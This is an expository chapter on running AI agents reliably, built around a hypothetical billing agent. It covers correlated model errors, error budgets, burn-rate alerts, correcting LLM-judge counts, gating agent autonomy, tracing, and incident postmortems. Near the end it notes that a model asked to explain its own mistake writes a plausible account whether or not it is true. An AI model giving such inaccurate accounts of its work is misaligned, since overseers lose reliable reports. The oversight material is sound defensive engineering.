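Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the more different model is also weaker, and accepts 25% of false claims, that share rises to 9.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues saw this small effect in 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second way of reading the activations, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The firm should therefore choose its second model by testing it on invoices the first model misread. It should also compare any panel with its best single member, because the best member did at least as well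 in several of these studies.

A clearer specification prevents mistakes that different models would otherwise share. If the late-fee policy says that a fee applies "after 30 days", all three coding agents may count from the invoice date when the firm meant the delivery date. Ron and colleagues suggest using disagreement between programs to find such ambiguous passages. But if every agent makes the same guess, the ambiguity stays hidden until a customer complains, so a person should also work through a few borderline cases by hand and add the answers to the specification.

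Voters also need different evidence. In Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, nine simulated voters each answer a yes-or-no question and are wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time. Now suppose that in 10% of cases they all receive the same bad evidence, which makes each of them wrong 80% of the time. The majority is then wrong in 98% of those cases, and its overall error rate is

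0.9 × 1.96% + 0.1 × 98.04% = 11.57%.

Almost all the errors now come from the shared evidence, so adding a tenth model that reads the same evidence would barely reduce them. The billing firm could give one model the scan of invoice 1047, another the supplier's original file, and a third the purchase order. A smudge on the scan would then affect only one vote.

Shared evidence also changes which results a person should review. Firms often send close votes to a clerk and accept unanimous ones. If the bad evidence makes each of Krishnamaneni's voters wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. In that case, checking close votes first does worse than checking votes at random. The clerk should therefore also review a sample of unanimous results.

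When votes differ, the harness can compare the agents' reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has a model judge which branch has better support. On four sets of questions, it was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. It can choose the right answer even when only one agent gave it, but it has nothing to compare when every agent gives the same wrong answer. The agents were small, old models, so the gain may differ with current ones.

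A check that uses no model, such as comparing the invoice amount with the firm's accounts, avoids the errors that models share. But whatever caused an error can also make the check miss it. If a clerk typed the wrong price into the system that produces both the invoice and the account balance, the two will match, and the customer will pay the wrong amount.

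## Service-level objectives and error budgets

Checks and votes reduce the number of wrong charges but do not eliminate them, so the billing firm has to decide how many it can accept. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in its first book on site reliability engineering, defines four terms for such decisions:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Service-level indicator | A measure of some aspect of the service | The share of invoices charged correctly |
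| Service-level objective (SLO) | A target for the indicator | 99% each month |
| Service-level agreement | A contract with consequences for missing the objective | The agent's supplier refunds part of its fee in any month below 99% |
| Error budget | The rate at which the service may fall short | 1% of invoices |

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends indicators that divide the number of good events by the total number of events. The error budget is then that total multiplied by one minus the objective. If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a month with a 99% objective, it may fail 1,000 of them. A faulty batch of scans that causes 500 wrong charges uses half the month's budget.

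### What happens when the budget runs out

An error budget affects decisions only if people agree beforehand what they will do when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such rules for an imaginary game service. The team releases changes as usual while the service meets its objective. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation.

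The policy targets changes because they account for roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood. For the billing agent, a change could be a new model, prompt or tool. But the agent's failure rate can also rise without any change by the firm, because a supplier sends worse scans or the provider updates the model. A freeze would then delay a new prompt that might solve the problem. Google Cloud (2018) also reports from experience that if developers keep working during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

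### Burn rate

An outage could use up a month's error budget in a day, so a monthly total would warn engineers too late. They therefore monitor the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the rate that the objective allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts until the end of the period. If the billing agent is allowed to fail 1% of its tasks but starts failing 10%, the burn rate is 10 and a 30-day budget lasts three days.

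Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests three starting thresholds. With 100,000 tasks spread evenly over 30 days, they work out as follows:

| Budget used | Burn rate | Failures by the billing agent | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in one hour | 14.4 | 20 in 139 tasks | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% in six hours | 6 | 50 in 833 tasks | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% in three days | 1 | 100 in 10,000 tasks | Open a ticket for the next working day |

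These thresholds need adjusting for lower objectives. With a 90% objective, even a total outage has a burn rate of 10, so the first alert can never go off. Many agents would need an objective that low, since the best model in the Terminal-Bench runs failed 29% of its tasks. Low traffic causes false alarms. If a service has a 99.9% objective and receives ten requests an hour, one failure produces an hourly burn rate of 100. Google's remedies include sending artificial requests, monitoring several small services together and measuring over a longer period.

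Burn rate is also accurate only if the firm counts failures promptly. A timeout registers within seconds, but the firm may not learn of a wrong charge until the customer complains weeks later, and the burn rate will look acceptable until then.

### From availability to the quality of decisions

Conventional indicators mostly measure whether a service responded and how quickly. Google says all systems should track correctness too, but that it is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet" because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. This division of labour makes less sense for an agent, because the people who run it choose its model, prompt and tools, which affect whether it acts correctly, for example by charging a customer the right amount.

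Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend the error budget to an agent's decisions. CASE is a scheme for governing agents in large companies, published in August 2026. It defines the budget as

B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions.

Hallucinated actions, policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside the agent's remit use up this budget, as do conventional failures. The number of bad invoices the budget allows depends heavily on whether it counts decisions or invoices. If each invoice involves five decisions, 100,000 invoices involve 500,000 decisions, and a 99% objective allows 5,000 bad ones. If each bad decision fell on a different invoice, 5% of invoices would be spoiled. The billing firm should therefore count finished invoices.

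*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a standard way to write such objectives. It adds characteristics such as autonomy and sustainability to ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and defines a language for agreements between an agent's supplier and its users. Each metric has a field for its uncertainty, and a drift metric subtracts the average in one period from the average in the next. In the paper's example, the average wait for the first token must be less than one second over the last ten messages. Ten messages are enough to reveal a slow service, but far too few to show whether an agent is right 99% of the time.

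Both schemes are still proposals. AgentSLA includes a program that checks whether an agreement follows the language's rules. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms they describe in large companies, but their three studies cover published incidents, tools and deployments, and none tests a budget for decisions. All 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of maturity. These scores are weak evidence about error budgets because they depend mostly on a company's weakest area, and none of the 35 showed any sign of monitoring how agents affect each other.

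*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the closest example in production, AI Operator, an agent that has run on thousands of incidents in Google's systems. Before an agent acts, a risk check considers the state of the error budget and other conditions, such as the time of day and any incidents in progress. This budget belongs to the service under repair and does not measure the agent's decisions. Google assesses those separately by comparing the agent's repairs with ones that engineers have verified.

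### When a model judge counts the failures

To count wrong charges, the firm has to know the correct ones. Google suggests measuring correctness either by feeding in data with known answers or by recalculating a sample with a slower, independent method. The billing firm could mix test invoices with real ones or have a clerk reread a random sample. Test invoices cover only the problems someone thought of, and clerks are expensive, so the firm may prefer to have a model judge every task.

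Suppose the agent fails exactly 1% of its tasks, and the judge catches 80% of the failures but also flags 3% of the good tasks. For 100,000 tasks, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good tasks | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,770 | 96,230 | 100,000 |

The dashboard shows a failure rate of 3.8%, nearly four times the budget, although the agent has met its objective. Thurgood's policy allows for miscategorised errors, but here they make up 79% of all flags.

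A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the reading. The observed rate equals the false alarm rate plus the true failure rate times the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Rearranging this gives the version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

true failure rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

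In the example, (3.77% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 1%. The formula works only if the firm knows the false alarm rate very accurately, as the same reading of 3.77% shows:

| If the false alarm rate is really | The true failure rate is |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.64% |
| 3.0% | 1.00% |
| 3.5% | 0.35% |
| 4.0% | Below zero |

An error of half a percentage point can therefore make an overspent budget look two-thirds full. The detection rate matters much less. If it were 70%, the corrected figure would be 1.15%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction elsewhere and replaces negative results with zero. On a dashboard, such a zero would mean only that false alarms could explain every flag.

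A firm can estimate the judge's error rates from tasks that people have also checked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for the uncertainty in these rates. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers narrow the final estimate to a range of ten percentage points. That may be enough to compare two very different models, but it is too wide to show whether a system is within a 1% error budget.

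The firm would need about 46,000 labelled good tasks to measure the billing agent's failure rate to within 0.2 points using the correction. If clerks instead checked a random sample and counted the failures, they would need only about 9,500 tasks. The judge is still useful for choosing which tasks to check. If clerks review all 3,770 flagged tasks and a random 5,000 of the others, they can estimate the rate to within about 0.12 points and also find 800 mistakes that the firm can correct.

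The 46,000 labels would be worth more if the firm could reuse them every month. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them for another model assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. A new model may make different mistakes or describe them more convincingly. A confident closing message easily swayed Advani's judges.

No formula can correct an indicator that detects none of the failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the agent's automated quality gate passed every conversation. With no detections and no false alarms, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero.

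In 220 conversations, the judge model wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of these as brand-voice problems. The gate did not use the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A firm can check for this kind of fault by submitting a few tasks it knows are wrong and confirming that the failure count goes up.

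### How many tasks reveal a change

Even with perfect labels, small changes in a low failure rate are hard to detect. To compare two periods with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the firm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled tasks in each. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700. At two minutes per task, a clerk would need more than 250 hours for each period, and a firm with 1,000 invoices a month would need nearly eight months of data on each side of the change. A rise from 1% to 3% takes only about 760 tasks per period.

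The firm could detect the smaller rise from the judge's uncorrected readings, with about 40,000 tasks in each period and no human labels. But an increase of 0.4 points in the judge's false alarm rate would look the same, so clerks would still need to check some of the flags before the firm froze its releases.

### When failures are not equally serious

An error budget treats failures as interchangeable. If the billing agent writes one clumsy sentence and deletes the customer database, it has used two of its 1,000 permitted failures. The firm could deal with this in three ways:

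| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity weights | A clumsy sentence costs 1 unit and a wrong charge 20, from a budget of 1,000 units | Better writing leaves room for more wrong charges |
| Separate budgets | 1,000 clumsy sentences and 50 wrong charges | Small budgets are hard to verify |
| No budget | The agent must never delete customer data | Counting cannot enforce it |

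Weights combine all failures into one number, but they let the agent trade one kind of failure for another. In a month with no email errors, the firm could make 50 wrong charges without breaking its policy. A realistic weight for deleting the database would exceed the entire budget, so the weight would only serve to ban deletion.

Separate budgets prevent such trades, and Telukunta and colleagues also recommend tracking the budget by type of violation. Collecting enough evidence is difficult. By the "rule of three", if n independent tasks contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A budget of 50 wrong charges in 100,000 is a rate of 0.05%, so showing that the agent meets it would take 6,000 checked tasks with no wrong charges.

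Some failures should have no error budget. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) says that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that Google's products can now cause losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data. An "error budget of zero" does not prevent these losses, because an alert comes only after the damage.

Preventing wrong actions requires limiting what the agent can do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* describes an agent that should change the address on account 123. Because of a typo in a support ticket, it changes account 132 instead, and the customer database still reports success. The proposed remedy is a permission that allows one change to the address on account 123 and then expires. This works only if the account number comes from something the customer approved,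 not from the ticket with the typo.

### Tying autonomy to the budget

Telukunta and colleagues also want the remaining budget to determine how much an agent may do without approval. They write this as

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t)),

where a is the agent's level of autonomy at time t and g never falls as the remaining budget grows. For the billing agent, the rule might be:

| Budget remaining | Largest charge without a clerk's approval |
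|---|---|
| More than half | $1,000 |
| Less than half | $200 |
| None | Every charge needs approval |

This rule has a clear advantage over granting autonomy once, because an agent that starts to fail automatically loses some of its freedom. But the rule depends on an accurate count of errors. If the judge missed many errors, the agent would have more freedom than its performance justified, and if the judge raised many false alarms, nearly everything would go to the clerks.

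The rule can also cause a cycle. When clerks must review every charge before it goes through, they stop many of the wrong ones, so fewer failures reach customers and the budget recovers. The agent then regains its autonomy and makes the same mistakes again. To avoid this, the firm should count rejected charges as failures.

A good record is also poor evidence about rare, severe errors. If the agent has completed 100,000 tasks without deleting customer data, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3 in 100,000, or three deletions a month. If the agent had the opportunity to delete data in only 200 of those tasks, the limit is 1.5% of such tasks. Giving the agent more autonomy also changes the work it does. An agent that handles $200 charges well may do worse on $1,000 charges, which could involve longer invoices and more disputes.

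A system can be close to a serious failure without having spent any of its error budget. Falzone and Sloss describe a 2021 incident at Google involving a program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use. The program received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice. The pending cut caused no failures during those weeks, so it used none of the error budget. When the program applied the cut, it caused a significant outage. Falzone and Sloss call such a condition a hazard state and recommend searching a system's design for hazard states before an accident happens. A billing agent with permission to delete customer records is in a hazard state even if it has never made a mistake.

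The budget is therefore a better reason to reduce autonomy than to increase it. An exhausted budget shows that something is wrong, provided the count is accurate, but a full one shows only that common kinds of failure are rare. Google's rules let its own agents act without approval only in specific, well-defined situations, and only after sustained success when measured against repairs that engineers have verified. If the risk looks unusually high, the control software sends the action to an engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that the tools themselves must be unable to take down production on their own, whoever uses them. The billing firm could likewise raise its agent's charge limit after several good months, up to a ceiling that the payment account enforces, but it should never let the agent delete customer data, however good its record.

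## Observability: noticing when answer quality falls

An error budget limits how many charges may be wrong, but engineers still need to find out why they went wrong. Monitoring means watching signals chosen in advance and raising an alarm when one crosses a threshold. Suppose it shows that the share of amounts failing the acceptance test has risen from 2% to 5%. To find the cause, an engineer has to ask new questions, such as whether the rejected invoices come from one supplier or whether the same version of the model read them all. Observability is the degree to which engineers can answer such questions from the data a system records, including questions nobody anticipated when building it.

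According to *Agent System Operations* (2026), agents' metrics, logs and traces are often too unreliable, incomplete or lacking in meaning to show that something is wrong, let alone where.

### What a trace records

A trace is the record of one run. It consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call, with its start time, duration, outcome and a link to the operation that caused it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording every model call, tool call, use of memory and decision. For invoice 1047, each part of the trace would help to explain a $400 charge:

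| What the trace records | What an engineer can find out |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the invoice text | Whether the scan already read "400" before the model saw it |
| The model requested and the model that replied | Whether the call went to a fallback model |
| Versions of the harness, instructions and tool descriptions | Which change came just before the error |
| The inputs and results of each tool call | Whether the document store returned the right invoice |
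| Every attempt, with its error message | Whether an earlier attempt had asked for $480 |
| The verdict of each check | Whether the acceptance test ran, and what it compared |
| Tokens, time and cost at each step | Whether the prompt was much shorter than usual, as it would be if a page were missing |

A firm that saves model replies for replay already has much of this, but two of the simpler entries are easy to get wrong. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that the span for a model call has to include automatic retries. Suppose the provider rejects the first attempt, the harness waits 20 seconds, and the second attempt succeeds in two seconds. A span that covers only the second attempt records a successful two-second call and omits the rejection and the wait.

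Providers also count tokens differently. OpenAI's count of prompt tokens includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's main count leaves them out. For a prompt of 26,000 tokens with 25,000 cached, OpenAI reports 26,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. A chart that copies both figures will make the Anthropic call look as if it cost almost nothing.

### Standard names and private data

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the fields in a trace so that tools from different vendors can read them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent's version, the requested model, the model that replied, token counts and the type of any error. The project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project had not officially released them by 21 August.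 On 4 December, Holloran reported that they still had the status "Development", so names can change. For example, the older version calls the count of tokens written to a cache `cache_creation`, and Holloran's guide calls it `cache_write`. A dashboard that looks for the old name could show zero without raising an error.

The conventions also include a standard way to attach an evaluation score to a model call, but the score has to come from something else, such as an acceptance test or a model judge.

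By default, the conventions leave out the instructions, prompts, replies and tool arguments. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* explains that this content is often sensitive, large and expensive to store, and that regulations may restrict it. The default is sensible, but it removes the evidence of a silent semantic failure, so a default trace of the $400 run would show successful calls but no amounts.

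A firm can instead record the content in the trace, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference in the trace. The separate store is better for the billing firm, because invoices contain names, addresses and purchases that most engineers don't need to see. The firm still has to decide when to delete the stored content. If it deletes prompts after 30 days and a customer complains after 45, the trace will show only that the run succeeded. It could keep a few fields longer, such as the invoice number, the amount and the versions in use.

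Many firms keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A rule that keeps every trace with an error and 1% of the others will discard 99% of silent failures. Firms should keep every trace from an agent that moves money.

### How hard a trace is to read

Even a detailed trace may not reveal the fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, ran five multi-agent applications and introduced one of ten faults into each of 250 runs, such as a slow tool, a corrupted result or a guardrail that failed to block a forbidden request. They removed the fault labels and asked models to identify the fault from the trace. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. No model identified both the type of fault and its location more than 22% of the time.

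The models had most trouble with faults that are visible only to someone who knows what should have happened. When a guardrail wrongly allows a request, the trace records "pass", as it would for a legitimate request. Giving the models a trace of a normal run on the same input helped with some faults, raising detection of an overfilled prompt by up to 55 percentage points, but it didn't solve the guardrail problem.

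These scores may understate what a careful reader could do. To fit long traces into a prompt, the researchers shortened each span, in one example from 13,802 characters to 245, which could have removed the evidence. But an engineer with a hundred spans to read will probably skim them. The billing firm should therefore keep traces of a few normal runs for comparison and record the rule each check applied as well as its verdict.

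### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case in which nearly every reply arrived on time and many were worse than they should have been. Three bugs overlapped:

| Cause | Symptom | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long prompts | Worse answers | 5 August | 4 September |
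| A wrong setting on some servers disrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

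The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

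Users could notice this before it was visible in an average. Suppose an ordinary request fails 20% of the time and a misrouted one 40%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 20% to 20.16%, a change detectable only with an enormous sample. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 23.2%. But routing was "sticky", so a person whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to return to it, and their failure rate would have doubled from the start.

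Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Neither its benchmarks nor releasing changes to small groups first had revealed the decline. The benchmarks missed it partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between models and hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not reported.

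The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on how many requests a chip processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic believed it had fixed the underlying problem, so it removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding the fault.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty setting and replaced the approximate method of ranking tokens with an exact one. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems; an evaluation on a separate test server would not have been exposed to the routing error.

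### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The next case involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, none of which affected customers who called the models directly:

| Change | Effect | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | Faster replies that users found less intelligent | 4 March | 7 April |
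| Claude Code deleted old reasoning from idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction limited the length of replies | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic's evaluations of the first change had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Evaluations can measure quality and waiting time, but they can't show which of the two matters more to customers.

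The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. After an hour without activity, the provider's cache no longer holds the conversation, and the next call has to process it all again. Anthropic wanted to make that call cheaper by deleting the old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started.

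This bug got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Each deletion also changed the start of the prompt, which caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes these explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. Charting uncached tokens per turn, with resumed sessions shown separately, might have exposed the bug sooner than any test of answer quality.

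The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the word limits.

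Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to these instructions. More of its staff will use the same version as the public. It will gradually release changes that might reduce quality, with a waiting period to let problems appear. Anthropic also tested whether its code-review tool could have caught the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, but a test on one known bug is little evidence of how many others such a review would find.

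### Why monitors catch some incidents and miss others

Automatic detection looks much better in a study of a Microsoft service that runs AI models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents in the service from April to June 2025. Automatic alerts detected 115 of them (about 74%) before a customer reported a problem.

The most likely reason is that these failures produced visible errors. The researchers assigned each of the 156 incidents an HTTP error code, most often the server error 500. Timeouts, crashes and exhausted memory accounted for many of them. A monitor can count such errors without evaluating the model's reply. Most of Anthropic's degraded replies, however, were valid responses with no error code.

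An earlier study supports this explanation. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to early 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services and 13.7% of those in other services. In 14.5% of the severe generative AI incidents, the service returned a result without an error, but the content was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these incidents. The lack of an error may not explain the whole gap, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors came from other kinds of software.

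The 74% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's record because Anthropic published six problems that were unusually hard to find, whereas Ranganathan and colleagues included every incident above a certain severity. Both sources also omit any decline that nobody noticed. The 74% is therefore a share of known incidents, and monitors must catch a smaller share of all failures if some were never noticed.

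### Gradual rollout, live evaluation and user reports

In a gradual rollout, engineers apply a change to a small share of traffic first and compare the results with the rest. If the billing firm tries a new prompt on 5% of its invoices, a bad prompt can harm only those invoices. The comparison has to include failed acceptance tests and corrected charges as well as server errors.

A rollout to a small share of traffic is slow to reveal rare problems. At 100,000 invoices a month, a 5% trial covers about 167 a day. If the new prompt fails only on forty-page invoices, which make up 0.5% of the total, the trial will include fewer than one of them a day on average. The firm could add more long invoices to the trial. A rollout also covers only the changes that go through it, and a provider's change to its model may reach all the firm's traffic at once.

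Live evaluation can catch such changes. The firm sends test invoices with known answers through the same route as real ones, hourly or daily. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap version that needs no answer key. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each of 189 model services and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible tokens. They treated a sharp shift from one day to the next as a suspected change, and found 37 of these at seven of the ten providers.

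This method shows that something has changed, but not whether the answers are worse. It would also miss a bug in the harness, such as the deleted reasoning, because the model is the same. Test invoices come closer to measuring quality, but only for the cases someone chose. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to detect silent changes in a model's behaviour.

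User reports cover cases that nobody selected in advance. They prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, and Wu found that people noticed most silent failures. But user reports come late, and they vary for reasons unrelated to quality. They also miss errors that customers have no reason to report, such as the $80 undercharge.

Complaints are more useful when the firm can connect them to changes. Each complaint should include its trace identifier, so the firm can look up which versions were in use. If the new prompt handles 5% of invoices but receives 15% of the complaints, the firm can pause the rollout before it knows the cause. A customer who complains can also give the firm permission to read the conversation, which solves part of the privacy problem.

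### Testing the alarms

If an alarm has never gone off, nothing may have gone wrong, or the alarm may be broken. Engineers can find out by deliberately causing a fault and watching the response, a method called fault injection. Its best-known form is chaos engineering, which is fault injection in production systems. Chaos engineering began at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies it to agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) lists several tools that do the same, including one that alters the replies from a model's interface. Most of this work tests whether the agent copes with faults, but fault injection can also test whether anyone would notice them.

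*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) applied it to a monitor for the personal assistant in the earlier study. The monitor checks the assistant's output every day against five fixed rules, each based on a past incident. One rule looks for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, a model judges the output and must quote its evidence word for word.

The rules caught all six known examples of bad output and flagged none of four good ones. Wu then disabled the rule responsible for each bad example and reran the test. The bad output got through every time, which confirmed that the disabled rule was the one that had caught it. Wu had reason to be suspicious, having once found 67 checks in the system that had been running empty commands for months.

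Wu first ran the monitor in shadow mode, where it recorded its verdicts without sending alerts. On its first run, it misclassified a repeated star rating as filler text, and Wu fixed the rule. The monitor then flagged nothing in 26 days of shadow mode or in 12 recorded days with alerts on. Wu does not call this a success, because without any flags there is no evidence of how often a flag would be right.

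The monitor had ten silent failures of its own. The program that started it never loaded the file containing the switch for alerts, so turning them on would have had no effect. After Wu fixed this, the monitor added its findings to the daily report only after the system had prepared the text used for scoring, so they could not affect the score. Both faults were outside the rules, so a test of the rules alone would have missed them.

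The billing firm could test its own alarm from end to end:

1. Take an old invoice with a known balance of $480, and connect the harness to a test payment account.
2. Replace the model's reply with a request to charge $400.
3. Confirm that the false request reached the acceptance test. If it didn't, a silent alarm proves nothing.
4. Confirm that the test rejected the request, the failure count rose and a clerk received the alert.
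5. Turn off the acceptance test and repeat. If the clerk still gets an alert, something else is producing it.
6. Label the run as a drill, and keep it out of the error budget.

The last step matters because Wu's own test software added invented failures to the monitor's real history for about two months.

Drills cover only faults that someone has thought of. Wu's rules missed all four examples of new kinds of bad output, such as an invented conference acceptance. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had produced no user-facing text for such a monitor to read. Wu therefore kept a weekly session in which a person reads the output, and now uses it mainly to look for unfamiliar problems.

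### What an incident report should contain

An incident report should let someone who wasn't there understand the failure and prevent the next one. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded what caused each incident, why monitoring missed it, how it was repaired, and what delayed the repair. Wu recorded who discovered each failure and which signal should have revealed it, then wrote tests for the failures the monitor could detect.

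Suppose the billing firm shortened its agent's instructions on 3 March, and the agent began charging some customers the amount before tax. The report might contain:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent undercharged 212 customers by $9,400 in total |
| Timeline | Change on 3 March, discovery on 20 March, reversal the same day |
| Versions | The model, harness and instructions before and after the change |
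| Cause | The new instructions omitted the line about including tax |
| Evidence | Traces of three wrong charges and one correct charge |
| Why no alarm went off | The acceptance test accepted any total printed on the invoice |
| How the firm found out | An accountant compared the month's payments with the amounts owed |
| Effects that remain | 212 unpaid balances, each needing a new charge with its own idempotency key |
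| Prevention | Compare amounts with the accounts, send a taxed test invoice every day, and run a drill on its alarm |

The entry for remaining effects is especially important for agents, because restoring the old instructions doesn't collect the missing money.

The report should separate the underlying fault from the event that made it worse. In August 2025, the change in traffic greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, but the routing error already existed. If Anthropic had reversed only the traffic change, 0.8% of requests might have continued to go to the wrong servers.

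The firm also should not rely on the agent's explanation of why it charged $400, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Instead, the firm should use the test payment account to run the affected invoices many times with the missing line restored and many times without it. If the errors disappear only when the line is present, the firm has found a cause it can fix.
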